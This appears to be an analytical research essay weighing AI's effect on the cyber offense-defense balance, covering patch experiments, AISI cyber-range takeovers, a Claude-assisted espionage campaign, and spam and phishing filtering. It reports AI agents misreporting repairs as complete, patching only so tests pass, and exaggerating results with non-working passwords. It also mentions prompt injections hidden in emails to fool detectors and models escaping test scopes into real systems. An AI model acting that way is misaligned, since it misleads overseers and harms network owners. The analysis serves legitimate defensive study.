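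Companies like Mozilla can repair flaws quickly once they know about them, because they employ people who know the code and can release new versions to users. Within three weeks of launching Claude Security, a tool that lets companies scan and fix their own code, Anthropic reported that customers had used it to patch over 2,100 flaws. That is about 700 a week, thirty times the rate at which the open-source flaws Anthropic reported were patched, even though the tool used a publicly available model weaker than Mythos Preview. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and on coordination between strangers.

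So the head start was worth most to organizations that already had developers to spare. Anthropic has since widened access, and the Cloud Security Alliance reports that about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries joined. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how the company reorganized the program into three levels of access in October. Anthropic also helps fund support for maintainers who have to sort through reports. This support may do more for open-source software than giving another hundred organizations a better search tool.

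Anthropic also plans to give developers less time to fix serious flaws, with a 30-day disclosure period starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers can find the same flaws within weeks. But a maintainer who needs two weeks per patch can meet the 30-day deadline for one flaw, not for ten that arrive together.

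### Whether AI can repair as well as it attacks

AI systems could shorten the queue by writing the patches too. The most direct evidence on whether they can comes from *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), in which Heldt, Turk and colleagues gave AI agents the same flaws to exploit in one task and repair in another. They used five software environments whose flaws had no published explanation or fix, since a model might otherwise reproduce an answer from its training data. Four contained flaws that the researchers had investigated, including some they had disclosed privately that were still unpatched. The fifth was a protocol they modified for the test.

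Seven agent systems, each a model plus the software that lets it use tools, attempted both tasks. Automatic tests scored them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair had to stop the attack and keep the program working.

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

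Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In environments C and D0, no system earned any credit for repair, so running more copies would not obviously have helped. Some of the systems that were best at attack were poor at repair. Qwen3.8 Max averaged 0.53 on attack and zero on repair, and Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 on attack and 0.22 on repair. GPT-5.6 Sol did better at repair than at attack, but both scores were low, at 0.23 and 0.13.

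A repair score of 0.5 may be easier or harder to get than an attack score of 0.5, and the researchers chose software they knew well rather than a random sample. The results are therefore weak evidence about which side AI helps overall, but good evidence that the balance varies from one flaw to another. In two environments built around weaknesses in cryptography, for instance, repair scored higher than attack.

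Heldt and colleagues also tested three systems on 209 memory flaws that were already public. In this test, they counted an attack as successful if it made the program fail in the expected way, and a repair as successful if it stopped that failure.

| System | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

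GPT-5.3-Codex appears to favor the defender, though the difference could be due to chance. It repaired slightly fewer flaws than GPT-5.5 and looks better for defense only because it was much worse at attacking. A defender would still rather have GPT-5.5, unless the attacker has it too.

Success in this test also meant only that the original attack no longer worked. To check whether a repair would last, the researchers tried other exploits on partly or fully repaired programs. They examined 524 intervals in which the first exploit had failed and nobody had changed the code between tests. In 92 of them, or 18%, another exploit succeeded. Many of these intervals came from the same working sessions, and in some the agent was still working on the repair, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. Still, a developer who tests only the reported attack could easily release a patch that leaves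 another way in.

In another experiment, attacking and defending agents took turns, and the attacker could read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, the researchers also counted a round as a win for the attacker if the patch broke the program, and they examined only five rounds closely. In one of those, the defender stopped the original exploit, then the attacker read the patch and found a way around it. Real attackers can do the same with any patch they can compare with the old version.

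The agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the nonpublic environments, they reported a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but 9 of those repairs earned less than full marks. Maintainers who rely on AI for patches therefore need independent tests, or must check each patch themselves. When the researchers told the agents where in the code the flaw was, repair scores rose by 0.11 to 0.19 in three of the five environments, so a finder who reports the flaw's location can make automatic repair easier.

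### Evidence for faster repair

Results from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, are more encouraging. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The flaws were planted in real open-source programs, such as the Linux kernel. Aggarwal and Singh report that the best systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25% in the 2024 semifinals. A year later those figures were 86% and 68%. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and an average task cost $152. All seven finalists released their systems for anyone to use.

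Repair improved faster than discovery from 2024 to 2025. The systems went from patching about two flaws for every three they found to about four for every five. If real flaws behaved like planted ones, a project could pass most of its flaw reports to such a system and leave the rest to its developers.

AI models have been less successful at repairing harder flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious and complex flaws in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests but left the underlying cause unfixed. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude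 that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to solve them.

That conclusion seems too broad for a test of six flaws chosen for their difficulty, and it is hard to reconcile with the thousands of patches that companies have produced with Anthropic's *Claude Security*. But it does support the way that product works, which is to propose a patch for each flaw and require a person to approve it before it goes into the program.

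Approval may then become the slowest step. Suppose a maintainer spends ten hours writing a patch and one hour reviewing one written by AI. If four in five AI patches are good and the maintainer rewrites the fifth from scratch, fixing five flaws takes 15 hours instead of 50. If only one in five is good, fixing them takes 45 hours, which saves only five. The benefit depends much more on the quality of the patches than on their number.

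Other copies of the AI could help review patches, for example by trying to break each one before a person looks at it. This is a good use for a majority of AI systems because each patch needs a separate check and the checks can run at the same time. The reviewing systems would have to try new attacks rather than repeat the original one, and would preferably run on a different model from the one that wrote the patch.

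Patches will not reach every machine, so owners also need protection that doesn't depend on patching. Anthropic recommends long-standing measures such as safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed activity logs. A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business may never get another patch, but the hospital can still disconnect it from the internet. This also guards against remote attacks that use flaws nobody has found yet.

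## Intrusions by AI agents and what stops them

Breaking into a network is different from finding a flaw in software. Someone looking for flaws can study a copy of the program privately and fail many times without anyone knowing, but an intruder has to work on the victim's machines, where failed attempts may be noticed. The intruder has to get into one computer, move to others, gain administrator rights, and then reach the data or equipment they came for. A flaw may help with only one of these stages, and some intruders get in with a stolen password instead of a flaw.

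Each stage of an intrusion can leave a trace, so defenders get several chances to notice it. In the earlier ten-step example, even a weak detector stopped most attacks. Having more AI systems than the attackers should therefore help defenders more in detecting intrusions than in searching for flaws, since those systems could watch every machine all day, but an alarm stops an intruder only if somebody acts on it in time.

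### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practicing attacks. A range called The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

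*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. But neither network had active defenders, and the models weren't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

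AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its network has separate areas for offices, administration and research, and its computers run automatic protection software (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Nobody planted a way in for the models, which started with a connection to the network but no password and had to gain control of the research computers.

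In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had done this in every completed run. The table includes run counts from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
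| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a technical fault stopped a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

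The test made the attack easier than it would normally be in several ways:

- No security team was watching, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them.
- A mistake in the setup let the models reach protected internal machines directly, when they should have had to take over an outer machine first.
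- One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the computers had no patches from September 2026 or later.

In other ways, Zero Energy was harder to attack than most real companies, because it had no employees to deceive and no forgotten old machines. AISI also thinks the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a person guiding them. The result shows that the best models can now break into a well-designed network that nobody is guarding, but it is much weaker evidence that they could break into one defended by a competent team.

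An attacker's speed would matter much more if defenders were responding than it does in a test without them, where a faster model only saves money. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. An intrusion lasting 42.6 hours would then succeed about 1% of the time, one lasting 15.4 hours about 20%, and one as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra's best run about 57%.

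Tests by private firms suggest that success still depends heavily on the task and the tools. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on attacks it had to carry out from start to finish, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest problems in a separate test on real software and hardware.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 American and Chinese models on a network that it describes as defended. Only Claude Mythos completed the whole intrusion, according to *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026). The firm then gave the fifteenth-place model some inexpensive software to organize its work, and that model matched Mythos. So defenders can't assume they are safe from an attacker whose model did badly in a test.

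### When defenders respond

Booz Allen used the network's security logs and intrusion sensors to score how far each model got. A real company needs someone to use those records to stop the attack, and the best recent evidence on whether that happens comes from attacks by humans.

In August 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published the results of two exercises in which its staff attacked organizations that run critical infrastructure. Both organizations had security teams, but only one team detected and contained the first intrusion, and CISA's staff gained high-level control of both networks, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). Two exercises are too few to show how often this happens, but they show that attackers can take over a network that has a security team, even after the team contains their first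 intrusion.

An experiment that pitted AI attackers against AI defenders who could respond would much more directly test the argument that a majority of good AI systems would keep us safe. After the Mythos test, AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy added protective software but had nobody to respond. If a range did have AI defenders, AISI could increase their number from one to ten to a thousand and see whether each increase stopped more intrusions.

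### Intrusions on the record

The first well-known intrusion campaign run mostly by AI became public in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Only a handful of the attempts succeeded. Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had achieved, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

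Anthropic caught the group by noticing suspicious activity on its own service. It banned the accounts, notified the affected organizations and shared its findings with governments, as described in The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*.

The defenders succeeded because of Anthropic's position, not because they outnumbered the attackers. The attackers were using Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could see activity against all thirty targets, while each target could see only the attack on its own network. Anthropic could also cut the attackers off without anyone's permission.

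That position disappears if attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines. In 2025, AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI later measured a smaller gap, but that was before the jump in ability with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Attackers are already making this change. In late November 2026 the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributes the rise largely to free hacking software combined with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers with these tools are faster and more thorough than those without them, and their attacks cost little to run.

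The NCSC also reported that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The agents were also noisy, which made them easy to detect. However, the NCSC learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet ones are likely to be missing from its sample. It warns that future tools may be stealthier.

One of the best-documented cases of 2026 is an attack on the European Commission, the first that the European Union has publicly linked to an AI tool. The Commission detected it on 22 October, took several applications offline, and confirmed the attack four days later, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026). By 19 November it had restored most of the applications and contained many elements of the attack, but it would not say whether the attack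 was over. Its spokesperson knew of no ransom demand, and the Commission had found no evidence of a data breach affecting its staff as a whole.

*European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack disrupted payroll, medical reimbursements and other staff services for more than ten days. Some of that disruption may have come from the defense, since the Commission itself took services offline. Doing so was probably much better than letting the attackers continue, but it means detecting an intruder doesn't prevent all the harm.

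A week before the Commission's announcement, the FBI had warned about the AI hacking tool that the attackers reportedly used. The FBI said that in some intrusions, attackers had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. With the 10% hourly chance of detection assumed above, about 73% of three-hour intrusions would succeed. To stop nine in ten, defenders would need a 54% chance of detecting and stopping the intruder each hour.

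Some recent intrusions had no malicious person behind them. Over the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests. In most cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did far more, but the company's own monitoring detected them. Like the cases the NCSC describes, these incidents suggest that many networks would be much safer if their owners did basic security well. Measures such as cancelling exposed passwords don't require defenders to outnumber attackers.

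### Why attackers exploit so few flaws

VulnCheck, the firm that criticized Project Glasswing, found no sign in the first half of 2026 that attackers were using a large share of the flaws AI has uncovered, as one might expect if AI helps them as much as these cases suggest. It identified 1,061 published vulnerabilities that people had discovered with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same as the share for all vulnerabilities published in those months, according to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026).

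With only 14 cases, chance could hide a fairly large difference. The underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The figure also covers only published flaws, so a zero-day that an attacker finds with AI and keeps secret won't be among the 1,061. The figure doesn't count victims either, and one exploited flaw in a popular program can do more damage than a dozen in obscure ones.

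The share stayed close to that level later in the year. By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck still put the exploited share near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. Any given flaw is still unlikely to be exploited, but if the share holds steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. At 1.4%, that number would be about 1,400 for 2026, compared with fewer than 700 for 2025.

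The low share could have several causes, and they have different implications for the future.

Defenders may be fixing flaws before attackers can use them. This must be part of the explanation for companies that repair their own software quickly, as Mozilla did with Firefox. It seems unlikely to be most of the explanation, because organizations commonly take weeks to install patches and many of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported still have no patch.

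Attackers may also have more flaws than they can use. A criminal who can already break into thousands of unpatched machines with one exploit gains little from a hundred more exploits. In that case, the low share of flaws exploited reflects a limited number of attackers and ways of making money more than the work of defenders. But if attackers had been working at full capacity, the share should have fallen by about half when the number of flaws doubled. It stayed roughly the same, which suggests that attackers expanded too, though security firms may also have become better at noticing exploitation.

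Or the attacks may not have happened yet. VulnCheck found that in the first half of 2026, exploitation came an average of 80 days after a flaw was published, down from 120 days in 2025. At that pace, attackers would not start using a typical exploited flaw published in June until late August or September, after the half-year count had ended. Glasswing began only in April, and similar programs at Microsoft and OpenAI in May, so most of their discoveries had little time to appear in the figures.

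The NCSC's statements fit a delay fairly well. In September, attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November the agency's head warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC described the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

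The record from the first half of 2026 is good evidence against the fear that attackers would immediately exploit every vulnerability AI found. But much of that record probably reflects attackers who had not yet caught up, so it is weak evidence that defenders will stay ahead.

### Skill and organization

In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), the security scholar Rebecca Slayton argues against the common view that computer networks inherently favor attackers. She defines the balance by comparing what each side gains from its operations, minus what it spends on them. Cost depends mainly on an organization's skill at building and managing complicated technology. In her view, attackers have done well mostly because many defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers usually have simpler goals.

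Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. She estimates that it very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders, although people often cite it as proof of how powerful attackers are. Precise physical damage requires detailed knowledge of the equipment and extensive preparation. She also estimates that both sides valued success at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so neither had much reason to care whose costs were higher.

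Attackers can now rent AI systems that supply some of the skill that used to require a trained team, at least for the kind of break-in that cost $168 in the Zero Energy test. Defenders can get the same skill this way, but they also need an up-to-date list of their machines, staff who remove old accounts, and managers who will accept an hour's interruption to install a patch. AI can help with much of this work, but buying more AI systems doesn't automatically meet these needs.

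Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, gives a further reason why defenders can't automate as freely as attackers. Martin (2026) explains in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that an attacking agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit either works or doesn't. A defending agent often gets no such signal. Its mistakes can also take down the systems it is supposed to protect, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. Chismon concludes that a person still has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

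If so, the number of people authorized to approve actions may limit the defense more than the number of AI systems does, just as maintainers' time limits the repair of flaws.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. Defenders' greater numbers are just one of the nine arguments on their side. Others are that defenders design their own networks and can observe what happens in them. The arguments on the attackers' side include their freedom to choose the target and the time, and the burden that bureaucracy and the need for reliability place on defenders.

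He doubts that anyone can add these up into a single balance, and thinks it is more useful to ask how AI will shift it. People will want to move the balance toward defense no matter who is ahead today. He lists 44 effects that AI might have on cyber conflict, some of which would help attackers and others defenders, and calls his assessments preliminary.

In the short run, the balance in break-ins seems to have moved toward attackers, as Chismon also expects for now. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes taking over a weakly defended network to reliably taking over a hardened one, and free tools gave many attackers cheap AI agents. Defenders became much faster at finding flaws and analyzing alarms, but no faster at getting permission to act.

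Defenders could reduce that disadvantage by deciding in advance which actions an AI system may take alone. The NCSC suggests judging each kind of action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those criteria, a hospital could let an agent disconnect a single office laptop for an hour without asking anyone, but shutting down the network that runs the intensive-care unit would still need a person's approval. The more actions a defender can safely let agents take alone, the more it gains from having many of them.

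## Spam filtering: a defense that works while letting some attacks through

Email providers already let software filter messages without human review billions of times a day, partly because users can easily retrieve a message wrongly put in the spam folder. LeCun compared AI assistants that screen out propaganda to these spam filters. The filters stop nearly all spam but still let millions of unwanted messages through every day, which does limited harm when the messages are ads for pills.

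### How a filter sorts mail

Filtering starts before any software reads the message, when the receiving server looks up the sender's internet address on blacklists of known spam sources. The operators of these lists use spamtraps, email addresses that belong to no one, so anything that arrives there is unsolicited. According to *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008), one such list held 4 to 6 million internet addresses at any given time in 2008.

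These early checks take little computation and remove a lot of spam. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, studied a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. In October and early November 2008, the early checks stopped between 32% and 56% of its incoming spam before it reached the content filter.

The server also checks authentication, which is evidence that a message comes from the sender it names. Gmail began requiring some form of authentication in 2022, and the number of unauthenticated messages its users received fell by 75% (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). In 2024 it added stricter rules for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. Senders might ignore such rules from a small provider, but few businesses can give up reaching Gmail's users. A large provider can therefore spread a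 protection that senders would otherwise not adopt until enough others had.

Authentication shows who sent a message, but a criminal can register a domain and authenticate it correctly. Website certificates have a similar problem. Anderson and Moore report that about 3% of websites were malicious, compared with about 8% of those certified by one large vendor. Criminals can also send spam through a reputable company's systems. The security company Kaspersky (2026) found scammers using OpenAI's team invitations to send spam from genuine OpenAI addresses.

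Messages that pass these checks go to a content classifier. A simple kind, the naive Bayes filter, compares how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

P(spam | words) / P(legitimate | words) = P(spam) / P(legitimate) × ∏ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)

The left side is the odds that the message is spam, given its words. The filter is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each kind of mail.

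Suppose half the mail from unknown senders is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1:1. If "pills" appears in 4% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, it multiplies the odds by 40. If "discount" appears in 10% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, it doubles them. A message with both words has odds of 80:1, or a 98.8% probability of being spam. But the spammer can add "Tuesday's meeting". If that phrase appears in 0.1% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail, it divides the odds by 20. They fall to 4:1, or 80%, and a filter that acts only above 95% delivers the message.

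The sender's reputation changes the starting odds that a message is spam. If a colleague's account sends one spam message for every thousand legitimate ones, a message from it with the same two suspicious words has only a 7% chance of being spam. A hijacked account with a good history is therefore valuable to a criminal.

Modern filters use many signals besides words. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) lists the sender's internet address, domain and authentication, as well as the actions of users. Users train the filter when they mark a message as spam or indicate that they want a sender's mail. This training has to continue because attackers keep changing their messages. Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next. A few hours can matter too. *2008* (Google, 2009), a review of that year's spam, describes a new virus that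 Google's filters began to quarantine five hours before an antivirus partner supplied a description.

Large providers can identify a spam campaign quickly because they receive so much of it. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages at a steady rate over an hour, and one recipient in a thousand reports the message immediately. A provider with a fifth of the mailboxes receives 10,000 copies and about ten reports in the first three minutes, which might be enough for it to block the remaining 190,000. A company with one in every 100,000 mailboxes receives ten copies in the whole hour and probably no reports.

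Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users (Wen, 2024, *Email scams surge over the holiday*). In 2024 it added a language model trained on spam, phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or opening something harmful) and malware. With this model, Gmail blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews a thousand times as many user reports each day. More AI labor helps the defender here because each report must be reviewed separately and users constantly supply examples.

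### How much gets through

In early 2009, the security firm MessageLabs found that about 76% of email was spam, according to eWeek. Kaspersky puts the share for 2025 at 45%. The two companies see different traffic, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but spammers clearly still send a lot of email.

The number of messages Gmail stops has barely changed. Zand and Eranti (2017), in *Understanding differences between corporate and consumer Gmail threats*, reported more than 10 million unwanted messages a minute, or over 14 billion a day. Kumaran put the 2023 figure at nearly 15 billion a day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* gives nearly 10 million spam emails a minute.

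Google has said for years that it blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. If the 15 billion messages it blocks each day are 99.9% of the total, about 15 million get through. Spread over 2.5 billion users, that is one message per person every five or six months. The true number could be lower, since Google says "more than", or higher, since a scam that nobody recognizes may never be counted.

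Some outside evidence supports such high rates. Kanich and colleagues arranged for a network of hijacked computers to send its spam to their own test accounts. Gmail put about one in 15,000 of the pharmacy advertisements in the inbox, Yahoo about one in 58,000 and Hotmail none. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760. They warn against ranking the services on one campaign, but all four let very few of the advertisements through.

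### What filtering does to a spammer's income

Kanich and colleagues wanted to know how spammers made money when hardly anyone seemed to buy from them. In 2008 they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled remotely). Storm's owners passed instructions through some of these computers to the others, and the researchers ran eight of the go-betweens. They changed the links in some of the spam so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the spammers' website.

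One campaign advertised a pharmacy. Two others, disguised as electronic postcards, tried to get people to install Storm itself.

| | Pharmacy | Postcards |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | about 124 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 31.2 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 6,548 |
| Purchases, or people who ran the program | 28 | 541 |
| Messages sent per success | 12.4 million | 229,000 |

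The 28 sales were only attempts to pay, because the copied shop showed an error at checkout. They would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. Kanich and colleagues estimated that they saw about 1.5% of the botnet, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at around $7,000 a day.

That income is decent but fragile. If the spammer keeps half of each sale as commission, a million messages earn about $4, while hiring someone to send them cost nearly $80. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspected that Storm's owners were sending the advertisements for themselves. They concluded that thin margins might make such spammers vulnerable to new defenses, but cautioned against applying their rates to other campaigns.

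A small improvement in filtering can badly damage a business like this. If a provider raises its blocking rate from 99% to 99.9%, it delivers a tenth as many spam messages, so the spammer's sales to its users fall by about 90% while the spammer's costs stay the same. Spammers can compensate by sending more, and Kanich and colleagues write that filters led them to do so.

Spam is costly even when filters work. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that it cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Society therefore lost about $100 for every dollar they collected, and would have lost much more if firms had not invested in filtering. It could bear these losses because it had far more money than the spammers and merchants did, which is some support for Zuckerberg's view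 that greater resources can hold off attackers.

### The McColo shutdown

On the evening of 11 November 2008, two companies cut off the internet connections they supplied to McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. Complaints to McColo had achieved nothing, but the two companies acted when the Washington Post showed them what it had found. The botnets stopped receiving instructions, and spam fell sharply.

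After McColo lost its connection, Google saw spam fall by 70%. Spamhaus, which publishes blacklists, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%. Others reported drops of anywhere from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus suggests that the low figures came from people who counted only the spam that got past blacklists. The hijacked computers were still infected, and they started sending spam again when McColo regained a connection through another company for a few hours.

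Clayton found that the spam that was easiest to catch fell the most. The British provider had rejected up to 900,000 messages a day because they were addressed to nonexistent mailboxes, and that number fell to about 50,000. Blacklists also caught a smaller share of what remained.

Spam volumes began to climb after two weeks, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). By late January they had risen 156% from their low, which would put them at about 77% of the old level. They recovered fully by the second half of March, four months after the shutdown. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) suggests that spammers were building sturdier botnets, or holding back some capacity to avoid drawing attention to another hosting company.

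A defender in the right place can therefore achieve a great deal, but attackers who survive will rebuild and make themselves harder to shut down. Four months of much less spam is worthwhile even if the spam then returns. Against an attacker preparing a single strike, the same reprieve would be valuable mainly if defenders used it to find the attacker or close the route of attack.

### When one message is enough

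In targeted phishing, also called spear phishing, the attacker instead studies a particular person and writes a message that this person has reason to believe. A single reply from an employee who has the right password may be enough. AI lets attackers send such messages in large numbers.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email sent to 101 recruited participants.

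| Kind of email | Share of recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Ordinary scam emails from online databases | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Produced entirely by AI | 54% |
| Produced by AI with human help | 56% |

If the groups were about equal in size, each had only about 25 people, too few to rule out that AI is noticeably better or worse than the experts. The gap between either of them and ordinary scams is too large to be due to chance. By comparison, about one in 33,000 of Storm's pharmacy messages led to a visit, though filters stopped most of the messages before anyone saw them.

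At a 54% click rate, an attacker who writes to ten employees is almost certain to get at least one click. If a filter stopped half of the messages, the chance would still be about 96%, assuming the employees act independently. A click is only the start of a break-in, but a moderately good filter helps little when the attacker needs only one success.

The evidence that AI writes better phishing than people do is weaker. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 25 people judged text messages tailored to them. They said they would probably have clicked on 28.0% of the messages written by GPT-4 and 21.3% of those written by people. The plausible range for the difference ran from 2.9 points in the humans' favor to 16.3 points in GPT-4's. The study used a simple prompt and human authors without special training, and it measured intentions rather than actual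 clicks. As the paper points out, AI doesn't have to write better than people to be dangerous, because it can write many more messages.

These messages seem to work in large part because they include personal details. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that AI had written using people's public social media posts. One group of participants rated these emails somewhat more realistic (4.17) than another group, with similar knowledge of phishing, rated real phishing emails from an archive (3.77). Among 35 of the AI-written emails, the more personal ones aroused less suspicion.

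AI-written phishing may also be harder for software to catch. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that the text of AI-written phishing is closer to that of legitimate mail than the text of older phishing is. In the Bayesian example, this is like filling a message with phrases such as "Tuesday's meeting" and leaving out "pills".

Researchers have had mixed results using AI to detect phishing. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) gave three models the same task in several languages.

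| Model | Phishing caught, in English | Legitimate mail flagged, in English | Legitimate mail flagged, in Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% | 12.9% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 24.1% | 44.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a test on nine phishing emails and 170 legitimate ones, so the catch rates are very rough. The false alarm rates are more reliable, and even the best model would hide more than two of every hundred legitimate English emails. Attackers who reworded their messages, translated them or hid instructions to the model in them succeeded 10 to 40% of the time. All three models are old by late 2026 standards. Newer models should do better, but attackers can use them too.

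*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) is more hopeful. It found that a conventional classifier could detect AI-written phishing. However, the test used only 88 of the roughly 300 emails the researchers had generated, and the models' safeguards had made many of the rest unconvincing. An attacker could avoid that problem by removing the safeguards from an open-weight model.

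However well a scam message is written, filters can still use the account it comes from and what it asks the recipient to do, which is usually to open a link or send something. According to Wen, Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, after AI writing tools had become common. That is encouraging, though some of the drop could come from scams that users no longer recognize. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability* concludes that language models increase attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders. That conclusion seems premature, since the experiment tested attacks on people and not a provider's whole defense.

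### Filtering against a single irreversible attack

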